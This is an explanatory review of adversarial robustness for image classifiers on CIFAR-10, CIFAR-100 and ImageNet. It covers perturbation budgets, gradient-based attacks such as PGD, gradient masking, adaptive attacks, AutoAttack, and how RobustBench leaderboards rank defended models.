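# Adversarial robustness on image benchmarks: what has been achieved and what the leaderboards show

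## Adversarial perturbations and how robustness is scored

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. On a photograph, it is typically too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an image classifier keeps giving the right answer despite such changes, and ordinary classifiers have almost none. Researchers have worked on the problem since 2013, and they mostly measure progress on three public image collections, with fixed limits on how large the change may be.

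### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "ship" or "truck". Its answer is the class with the highest score. The scores depend on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a standard final step turns them into probabilities that add up to one. The loss is a number that measures how bad the output is, given the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. For a picture of a horse, the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "horse" a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gives "horse" a probability of 0.01.

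Training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, using a gradient that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The same calculation works for the pixels of an image, with the weights held fixed. The resulting gradient has one entry per pixel value, which gives the direction in which a small change to that value raises the loss, and how steeply. Anyone who has the model can therefore compute, in one pass, how to change every pixel value to make the answer worse.

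### How adversarial examples came to light

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) treated finding an adversarial perturbation as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier assign that label to x + r, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. The exact problem is hard, so they approximated the answer with a general-purpose optimiser. They succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classify randomly chosen pictures as "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

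On handwritten digits, one small network misclassified every adversarial image at an average distortion of 0.058, but random noise nearly twice as strong caused no errors. Images built against one digit classifier also caused errors on the others, at rates between 2% and 87%, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation based on linear models in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value shifts by a tiny amount epsilon, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum grows by epsilon × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixel values, even though each value still shifts by only epsilon. With 3,072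 pixel values and an epsilon of 8/255, the sum moves by about 96 times the average weight size. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and if all the weights are equally large, they typically move the sum by only about 1.7 times the size of one weight.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, is one line:

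perturbation = epsilon × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, x the image, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image. The attacker uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by the full epsilon. This raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, for which this step is exactly the worst possible one. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 reached an error rate of 87.15% with an epsilon of 0.1, but the pixel values were rescaled, so this epsilon is not directly comparable with later ones. The damage done by such a crude step supports the linear explanation but does not prove it, since following the gradient would also increase the loss for many nonlinear functions.

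### The three image collections

Researchers have done most of this work on CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), of which 10,000 form the test set. Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. CIFAR-100 has the same format and size but a hundred classes, so it has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

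ImageNet is closer to ordinary photography. The version in general use comes from an annual competition, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers keep the test labels hidden, so researchers normally report results on the validation images. Because attacking all 50,000 takes too much computing, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the most used public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, fixed a random subset of 5,000 for everyone to use. ImageNet photographs vary in size, and a common recipe shrinks each one and cuts out a square of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers at three per pixel.

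### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies which changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one, either no experiment could contradict the claim that a defence works or any experiment could. A claim of robustness to "small changes" has this problem because "small" is undefined. If the claim instead covers every change of at most 8/255 per pixel value, a single counterexample refutes it for a given image.

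The benchmarks assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the full model, including its weights and defences, and can compute any gradient. Many real attackers would have less access, but the purpose here is to measure robustness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the usual reason for assuming full access, which is that it permits the strongest attacks and these give the most accurate measurement. A defence that depends on secrecy also stops working once its design is known.

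Two measures of a perturbation's size are in common use. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The l2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and perturbed images when each is treated as a point with 3,072 coordinates, the number of values in a CIFAR image. Epsilon is the largest perturbation allowed under the chosen norm. Croce and colleagues set epsilon at 8/255 under l-infinity and 0.5 under l2 for both CIFAR datasets, and at 4/255 under l-infinity for ImageNet.

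An epsilon of 8/255 allows an attack to raise or lower every red, green and blue value in an image at once, each by up to eight brightness steps out of 255, or about 3% of the pixel range. If every value in a CIFAR image changes by the full amount, the l2 length of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. This is about three and a half times the usual l2 budget of 0.5, which allows a change of only 2.3 brightness steps per value when spread evenly over the image.

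| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 | commonly 224 × 224 |
| Numbers per image | 3,072 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Images in the robustness test | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Usual l-infinity epsilon | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| l2 length of the largest such change | 1.74 | 1.74 | 6.1 |

The l2 and l-infinity rules each allow changes that the other excludes, so the l2 test is not simply an easier version of the l-infinity test, and a score under one norm does not convert into a score under the other. For example, an attacker with an l2 budget of 0.5 can change a single value by half the full range, which the l-infinity rule forbids.

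The ImageNet limit is 4/255 per value, half the CIFAR limit. The largest allowed change still has three and a half times the Euclidean length, because an ImageNet image has 49 times as many values to alter. Croce and colleagues use 4/255 at every model resolution because the l-infinity limit applies to each value separately. They acknowledge that attacks on models with different resolutions are then not fully comparable, and treat resolution as a design choice, like network architecture.

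Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than 1/255, because eight-bit images cannot store them. A budget of 8/255 is well above that limit and is justified by a different assumption, that a person would still give the altered image its original label. Croce and colleagues adopted thresholds that earlier work had chosen on this basis. If the assumption failed and a permitted change turned an image of a horse into an image of something else, the benchmark would count a correct answer as an error.

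### Two accuracies and two bounds

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. An ordinary model can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a conventionally trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The software page that Croce and colleagues maintain lists 0.00% robust accuracy for the same network under the l2 limit of 0.5. It also lists a standard ImageNet classifier with 76.52% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at 4/255.

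A robust accuracy of zero measured this way is reliable, but a high one is less certain because an attack tests only some of the permitted changes. The true robust accuracy is the share of images for which no permitted change leads to a wrong answer. Trying every change is impossible in practice. Even if each of the 3,072 values could only be pushed fully up or fully down, there would be 2 to the power of 3,072 combinations, a number with 925 digits. Some exact methods avoid trying every combination, but they do not scale to large networks, and the problem is NP-hard (no efficient general method is known) even for very small ones.

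Researchers search for a permitted change to each image that makes the model err, using attacks that follow the gradient or probe at random. If an attack finds one, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, either no such change exists or the search missed it, and the result doesn't show which. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

Mathematical proof works from the other side. Certified accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly for which no allowed perturbation can change the answer, by proof. A proof method may fail on an image that is in fact safe, so certified accuracy is a lower bound. Unaltered images count among the permitted ones, which puts clean accuracy at the top of the chain:

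certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy

Weaker attacks give a looser upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues give an example on their software page, using 50 CIFAR-10 images and one fixed model. The model classifies 46 of the images correctly before any attack. After a plain gradient attack, it classifies 29 correctly, or 58%. An improved version of the attack lowers the count to 27, and adding a second loss function to the search lowers it to 26, or 52%. The gap between attacks can be much larger than these six points. For a network with an unusual activation function called k-Winners-Take-All, the original publication reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench runs on every entry, lowered it to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues restarted one of the four attacks 30 times instead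 of once, the figure fell to 7.40%.

Occasionally both bounds are available and nearly meet. One CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, from a method that trains networks to be easy to verify, has a robust accuracy of 32.64% under attack and 32.24% by proof, a difference of 40 test images. Training for verifiability lowers accuracy on clean images, which is only 44.73% for this network. Most leaderboard entries do not have both bounds. Croce and colleagues decided against measuring lower bounds because proof methods often badly underestimate robustness, especially for models that were not trained to be verified.

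Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 100%, while the best robust accuracy at 8/255 is barely above 70%. That robust accuracy is a large recovery from zero, but it is an upper bound, and we don't know how much of it would survive an attack that nobody has yet tried. We also don't know how much of the remaining gap better training could close.

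## How attacks estimate robust accuracy

Measured robust accuracy is the share of test images a model still classifies correctly after an attack searches for changes that cause errors, so the score depends on how good the search is. Most searches build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which replaces the single large step of the fast gradient sign method with many small ones.

### Projected gradient descent

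Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. Under the l-infinity limit, each step is:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x(t), y)) )

Here x(t) is the image after t steps, J is the loss, and α is the step size, usually smaller than epsilon. Π is projection, which moves the result back to the nearest permitted image. Under l-infinity, projection clips each pixel value separately so that it stays within epsilon of the original and between 0 and 1. Under l2, the attacker moves a fixed distance along the gradient itself, and projection shortens the whole perturbation if its length exceeds epsilon.

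A toy classifier with two classes and three pixel values shows the steps. The pixel values are 100, 200 and 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, epsilon is 8 and the step size is 3. Let a, b and c be the changes to the three values, and suppose that the wrong class's score minus the right class's score is

M = −24 + 2a − b + 0.5ab − c

The classifier misclassifies the input when M is above zero. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss rises whenever M rises, so the gradients of the loss and of M have the same signs.

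| Step | Signs of the gradient | Values after the move | Values after projection | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 100, 200, 2 | −24 |
| 1 | +, −, − | 103, 197, −1 | 103, 197, 0 | −17.5 |
| 2 | +, +, − | 106, 200, −3 | 106, 200, 0 | −10 |
| 3 | +, +, − | 109, 203, −3 | 108, 203, 0 | +3 |

Projection changes the third value at every step because a pixel can't be darker than 0. It also changes the first value at step 3, because 109 is nine away from the original 100, which is more than the attack allows. After three steps, the classifier mislabels the image.

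The fast gradient sign method fails on the same example. It would move every value by the full 8 in the direction of the first gradient, giving 108, 192 and 0, and M would fall to −30. The first gradient points towards lowering the middle value, but once the first value has risen by more than 2, raising the middle value helps instead. PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so it switches to raising the middle value.

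PGD can still stop at a local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the loss although a better point exists elsewhere. Attackers therefore start from a random point within the limit and often repeat the attack from several. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around individual test images and found many maxima that were far apart but had almost the same loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though they allowed that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. Their evidence came from ordinary and adversarially trained networks, which have informative gradients, unlike many later defences.

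### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides the gradient that attacks follow, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. Most tiny changes then have no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. But a slightly larger change that moves pixel values to the next level may fool the model as easily as it would without the rounding.

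Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways a defence's design can keep an attacker from getting useful gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices, such as resizing each image by a random amount, so a gradient computed for one choice misleads the attacker about the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop of computation before classifying, because the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control as it passes back through every round of the loop.

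Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation to attack defences with shattered gradients. The attacker runs the defended model unchanged to get its output, but when computing the gradient, replaces the operation that shatters it with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defences clean up the image and return something close to what they received, and for these the replacement can be a function that returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. The same substitution also worked against one defence with vanishing gradients.

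Random defences call for expectation over transformation, in which the attacker averages the gradient over many of the defence's random choices at every step:

∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) × (∇ₓ f_r₁(x) + … + ∇ₓ f_rₙ(x))

Here f_r is the model's output (or the loss computed from it) when the random choice is r, E is the average over all random choices, and r₁ to rₙ are n independent draws. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step to get a usable gradient against a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, and their attack cut the defence's accuracy to 0%.

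They applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to have white-box robustness but had no proof of it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly. A defence that randomly resized and padded ImageNet pictures had 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack, but 0.0% under the new attacks. Another, which used a generative model to clean CIFAR-10 images, fell from 46% to 9%. The partly defeated defence kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits.

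Adversarial training trains a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Combined with a method that recoded pixel values as strings of zeros and ones, it was reported to reach 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the new attack reduced that to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training kept 47% at the same epsilon without the recoding, so the recoding had made the model less robust. The two defences whose reported results held up in the study were both forms of adversarial training.

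Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking that anyone can check for:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack
- an attack without access to the gradients beats one that has it
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a much larger epsilon does not make the attack much more successful
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images

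An attack that may replace the whole image should reduce robust accuracy to zero, so any accuracy that remains is a sign that the attack is failing. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one many-step attack that used the cross-entropy loss still left a small network with 16% robust accuracy at an epsilon of 255/255, where any pixel may take any value.

### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for one particular defence by someone who knows how it works. By 2020 nearly every new defence came with a test of this kind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen such defences from three leading conferences and got around all of them using only known techniques. They had picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. It does show that peer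 review and an attempt at an adaptive attack were together not enough to catch large errors.

The thirteen include a detector for manipulated speech and several methods that reject suspicious images, so their scores do not all compare. These six figures are for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity limits:

| Defence | Epsilon | Accuracy in the earlier evaluation | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
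| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 0.031 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference, on an adversarially trained model | 8/255 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (can reject images) | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

The three defences that kept more than 30% robust accuracy all involve adversarial training, and their additions to it improved robustness little or reduced it. Mixup inference blends each input with other images at random, but its underlying model reached 42.5% without blending. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs them. Combined with adversarial training, it scored lower than the same kind of network trained adversarially without it, which reaches 40% or more.

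Some of the original tests stopped the attack too early. The ensemble-diversity defence trains several networks to disagree in their less likely answers, and its designers tested it with ten steps of PGD. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and repeating the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves along the model's decision boundary towards the original, lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times lowered it to zero.

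Randomness in defenses caused other evaluation errors. The original evaluation of Mixup inference ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting perturbations, but each run had followed an unreliable gradient, which averaging the results could not fix. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over the blended images within every step. For ME-Net without adversarial training, averaging the gradient over 40 random deletions per step lowered accuracy from 35% to 15%.

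A less obvious mistake is to maximise the wrong quantity. In one version of asymmetrical adversarial training, an ordinary classifier proposes a class and a separate detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, although only the proposed class's detector determines whether the image is accepted. An attack that chose one wrong class and targeted only that class's detector reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

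Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied. This makes it hard to compare dozens of models, since an expert may need days to attack each one and two experts may not try equally hard.

### What AutoAttack does

AutoAttack needs no adjustment for the model under test. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. Two of its four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), their improved form of PGD.

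Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout, and its results depend heavily on that size. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, so running more iterations does not necessarily make the attack stronger. APGD shrinks the step as it runs, so it searches widely at first and makes finer adjustments later. It starts with a step of twice epsilon, enough to cross the whole permitted range, and adds a little of the previous movement to each new step. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step was not halved at that check. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far.

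The two versions of APGD differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy. Write z₁, z₂ and so on for the model's raw class scores, known as logits, and z_y for the logit of the correct class. Then

cross-entropy = −z_y + ln(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … )

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss fades when the model is very confident. For example, if an image has logits 10, 7 and 5 and the first class is correct, the model gives that class a probability of about 0.95, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change the model's prediction on any image, because the order of the scores stays the same. But it makes the probabilities of the wrong classes so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD stops changing the image. A defence can therefore appear robust merely because its logits are large.

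The other version uses the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein designed to avoid this:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For logits 10, 7 and 5, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 5) = −0.6. For 1,000, 700 and 500, it is −300/500 = −0.6. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, because the number cancels in the fraction. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it either, because both differences stay the same. The loss is negative while the model is right and becomes positive once a wrong class has the highest logit.

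AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class at a time. It tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

An attack's loss function can greatly change the estimate of robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's test, one CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy loss and 0.00% against APGD with the DLR loss.

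FAB, the third attack, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, whereas APGD tries to maximize the loss within a fixed limit. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong class as flat near the current image, moves towards that boundary, and repeats. The attack succeeds if the final perturbation is smaller than epsilon.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can make progress on a model whose gradients are useless to an attacker. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, checks the model's scores, and keeps the change if the scores moved toward a wrong classification. It makes up to 5,000 such queries per image.

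AutoAttack runs the four attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. For CIFAR-10, this means the model still classifies it correctly after 100 steps with cross-entropy, 900 with the DLR loss, 900 with FAB and 5,000 queries from Square Attack.

### The 2020 test of published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. Of these, 49 always give the same answer for the same image, and AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than originally published for all but one of them. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation. For another nine results, from models that make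 random choices, Croce and Hein averaged gradients over 20 draws. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Five of the CIFAR-10 models, at an epsilon of 8/255 or 0.031, show how the four attacks complement each other. The figures are robust accuracies in percent:

| Training method or defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
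| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Control of neural level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

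On the first two models, the three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within about two points of each other, and Square Attack is weaker. This is normal when gradients are informative. The published robust accuracies for these models were about three points too high. On the next two models, attacks using the cross-entropy loss fail badly, but FAB and the attack using the DLR loss work. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB is completely ineffective and Square Attack is the strongest.

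The errors were mostly in defences that scored poorly once properly tested. Among the ten CIFAR-10 models that proved most robust at 8/255, none had its robust accuracy overstated by more than 4.58 points. Several methods reported as setting robustness records were weaker than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. The measured robust accuracy of that network fell by three points, which fits their conjecture about PGD reasonably well for networks trained the same way.

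### What AutoAttack can miss

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defence, so it misses some weaknesses that an attack designed for a particular defence would find. The k-Winners-Take-All defence replaces the network's usual activation function with one that keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and a gradient describes it only in a minute region around the image. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network of the same type by estimating the overall slope of the loss from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step, and measured a robust accuracy far below AutoAttack's 18.50%.

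Croce and colleagues modelled a warning flag in AutoAttack on that defence. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved, since Square Attack uses less information and should not do better. Other flags warn of zero gradients, random behaviour, or an optimisation loop that runs during classification, all of which make the standard attacks unreliable. When the benchmark paper appeared, k-Winners-Take-All was the only leaderboard entry that had triggered the Square Attack warning. That warning detects masking only if Square Attack succeeds, so it would miss masking that defeats both Square Attack and the gradient-based attacks.

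Masking can also arise unintentionally. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites work showing that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and other settings. PGD can therefore give an unreliable estimate even when a model was trained with a familiar method.

AutoAttack's standard version also covers only the norms it was built for. When an attack can change only a few pixels, but by any amount, ordinary PGD tends to get stuck because of the shape of the set of permitted images. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, therefore had to assemble a separate ensemble of attacks for this case.

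### Stronger and cheaper attacks since 2020

Where researchers have published direct comparisons, later attacks have lowered AutoAttack's scores very little for leading adversarially trained models. According to Croce and colleagues, a further attack called MultiTargeted reduced the scores of the three highest entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in 2021 from 66.58% to 66.56%, from 65.88% to 65.87% and from 64.64% to 64.58%, a difference of at most six images out of 10,000.

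Talluri reports that an attack called Margin Decomposition did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Margin Decomposition addresses cases where the gradient of one part of the loss is much larger than the gradient of another and misdirects the attack. However, the number of wins doesn't measure how far the scores fell, since a win by one image counts as much as a win by a thousand.

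Much recent work aims for the same estimate with less computation. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) returns to the cross-entropy loss and rescales the logits to keep rounding errors in the gradient small. On the second of the three leaderboard models above, this single attack estimated robust accuracy at 65.95%, compared with 65.87% for AutoAttack. The gap was larger on an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model, where the attack gave 29.28% and AutoAttack gave 28.86%. Both of the single attack's estimates were higher than AutoAttack's, and so less accurate.

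*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points to the Minimum-Margin Attack as another attempt to get reliable estimates with substantially less computation. The paper also warns that weak or badly configured attacks still overestimate robustness.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines several attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest successful perturbation of each image, and gives the whole set a fixed budget of between 4,000 and 12,000 queries. The estimated robust accuracy at any epsilon is the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than that epsilon, so one run gives estimates for every epsilon. AutoAttack has to run again for each new epsilon, and scores at 8/255 alone cannot show whether the model that leads there would also lead at 4/255.

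Shortcuts can also raise scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB and cut the steps per attack from 100 to 40, and its robust accuracies were about half a point higher than RobustBench's for the same models. The paper argues that this does not affect comparisons among its own models, since all of them faced the same reduced test. The difference still matters for comparisons with published scores, because half a point is many times the reduction that MultiTargeted achieved on the leading models of 2021.

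## What RobustBench and other public trackers show

Researchers usually look at RobustBench to see how robust the best image classifiers are. It runs AutoAttack on every entry under the same limits, and it grew out of an earlier table of AutoAttack results, which it later replaced. In *VanillaBench*, a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 defended models on RobustBench's four main leaderboards: 98 for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, 20 for CIFAR-10 under l2, 38 for CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet.

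### How a model gets its score

Researchers usually submit their own models. They run RobustBench's software, which measures clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and post the results on the project's GitHub page, along with the architecture, the epsilon and the robust accuracy reported in their paper. Croce and colleagues then run the test independently to check the results. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack can be well below the published figure. For example, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) reported 58% for a model that scored 53.42% under AutoAttack, according to the sample file that Croce and colleagues give to submitters.

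Submitters can release their model through the Model Zoo, a collection that anyone can download, or send it privately by email. A private model still gets a place on the leaderboard, but outsiders cannot try their own attacks on it.

Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a listed model can report it, so the leaderboard has two columns for robust accuracy. One gives the AutoAttack result, and the other, "best known robust accuracy", gives the lowest figure from any evaluation. Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure is the closest to the true value. RobustBench now ranks models by this second column, a change listed in its release notes as "sort models including external evaluations".

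On the CIFAR-10 l-infinity board, the two columns differ for 16 of the 99 entries, which include one undefended network for comparison. The outside attack lowered the score by 0.13 points or less in eleven of these, and by more than two points in four. The other 83 entries have the same figure in both columns. This agreement is weak evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks, because the columns also match when nobody has tried such an attack.

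Another column shows whether AutoAttack's own warnings suggest that its result is unreliable. On this board, RobustBench marks two entries as potentially unreliable and about a third as "unknown". One of the two is k-Winners-Take-All. The other takes an existing robust network and adds a block that solves a differential equation. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but its score fell to 64.20% when evaluators built adversarial images against the original network and tried them on the modified one. Without this correction, the model would rank fourth instead of sixteenth.

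The "extra data" column is easy to misread. A tick normally means that the model trained on additional real images, which improve both clean and robust accuracy. Synthetic images do not count towards a tick, although a note under the entry mentions them. The highest-ranked CIFAR-10 model has no tick, but it trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 for every image in the official training set. The second-ranked model, a modified copy of the first, has a tick.

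### Which models RobustBench excludes

Croce and colleagues admit a model to RobustBench only if it has useful gradients, always gives the same output for the same image, and classifies without running an optimisation loop. They impose these rules because AutoAttack reliably estimates the robustness of models that meet them, and no standard test does this for models that don't.

Some models defeat gradient-based attacks by making the gradients zero, for example by rounding their input. Attacks that use only the model's outputs still work but are generally weaker. An attacker can also replace the rounding step with a smooth substitute when computing gradients, but the right substitute depends on the defence. Croce and colleagues knew of no defence that relied on zero gradients alone and achieved competitive robustness.

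Randomized models make robust accuracy harder to define as well as to measure. Suppose a model classifies a perturbed image correctly in 90% of runs. A test that tries the image once will probably count it as robust. An attacker who can submit the same image ten times has a 65% chance of causing at least one error, since 0.9 to the power of 10 is about 0.35. Robust accuracy therefore depends on how many times the attacker can submit the same image, which makes no difference for a deterministic model. Averaging gradients over many runs often helps the attacker, but Tramèr and colleagues found cases where it was not enough.

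Some defences solve a small optimisation problem for each image before classifying it, for instance by searching for a cleaner version of it. Computing gradients through that search is difficult or takes an enormous amount of computation, so evaluators normally design loss functions by hand to attack each defence.

The rules can exclude useful defences, since randomness can improve robustness and some methods depend on it to prove that a model is robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that excluding whole families of defences may bias the leaderboard, and they promise to lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test appears. They prefer a narrower leaderboard with trustworthy scores to an open one on which some scores are far too high. Croce and Hein's 2020 retests, in which all nine randomised models lost accuracy, support this choice.

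### Two columns, two leaders

In 2026, papers named different models as the most robust on CIFAR-10 because the leader depends on whether models are ranked by AutoAttack result or by best known accuracy. *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an already robust network and adds an operation that removes small variations in its internal features, leads all four boards by AutoAttack result. By best known accuracy, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues leads on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity, two networks from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) lead on CIFAR-10 under l2 and on CIFAR-100, and *MIMIR* (2023) leads on ImageNet.

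| | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader by best known accuracy | Bartoldson and colleagues | *Better Diffusion Models* | *Better Diffusion Models* | *MIMIR* |
| Its robust accuracy | 73.71% | 84.97% | 42.66% | 59.68% |
| Its clean accuracy | 93.68% | 95.54% | 75.22% | 78.62% |
| *MeanSparse*, AutoAttack | 75.28% | 87.28% | 44.78% | 62.12% |
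| *MeanSparse*, best known | 73.10% | 84.33% | 42.25% | 58.92% |
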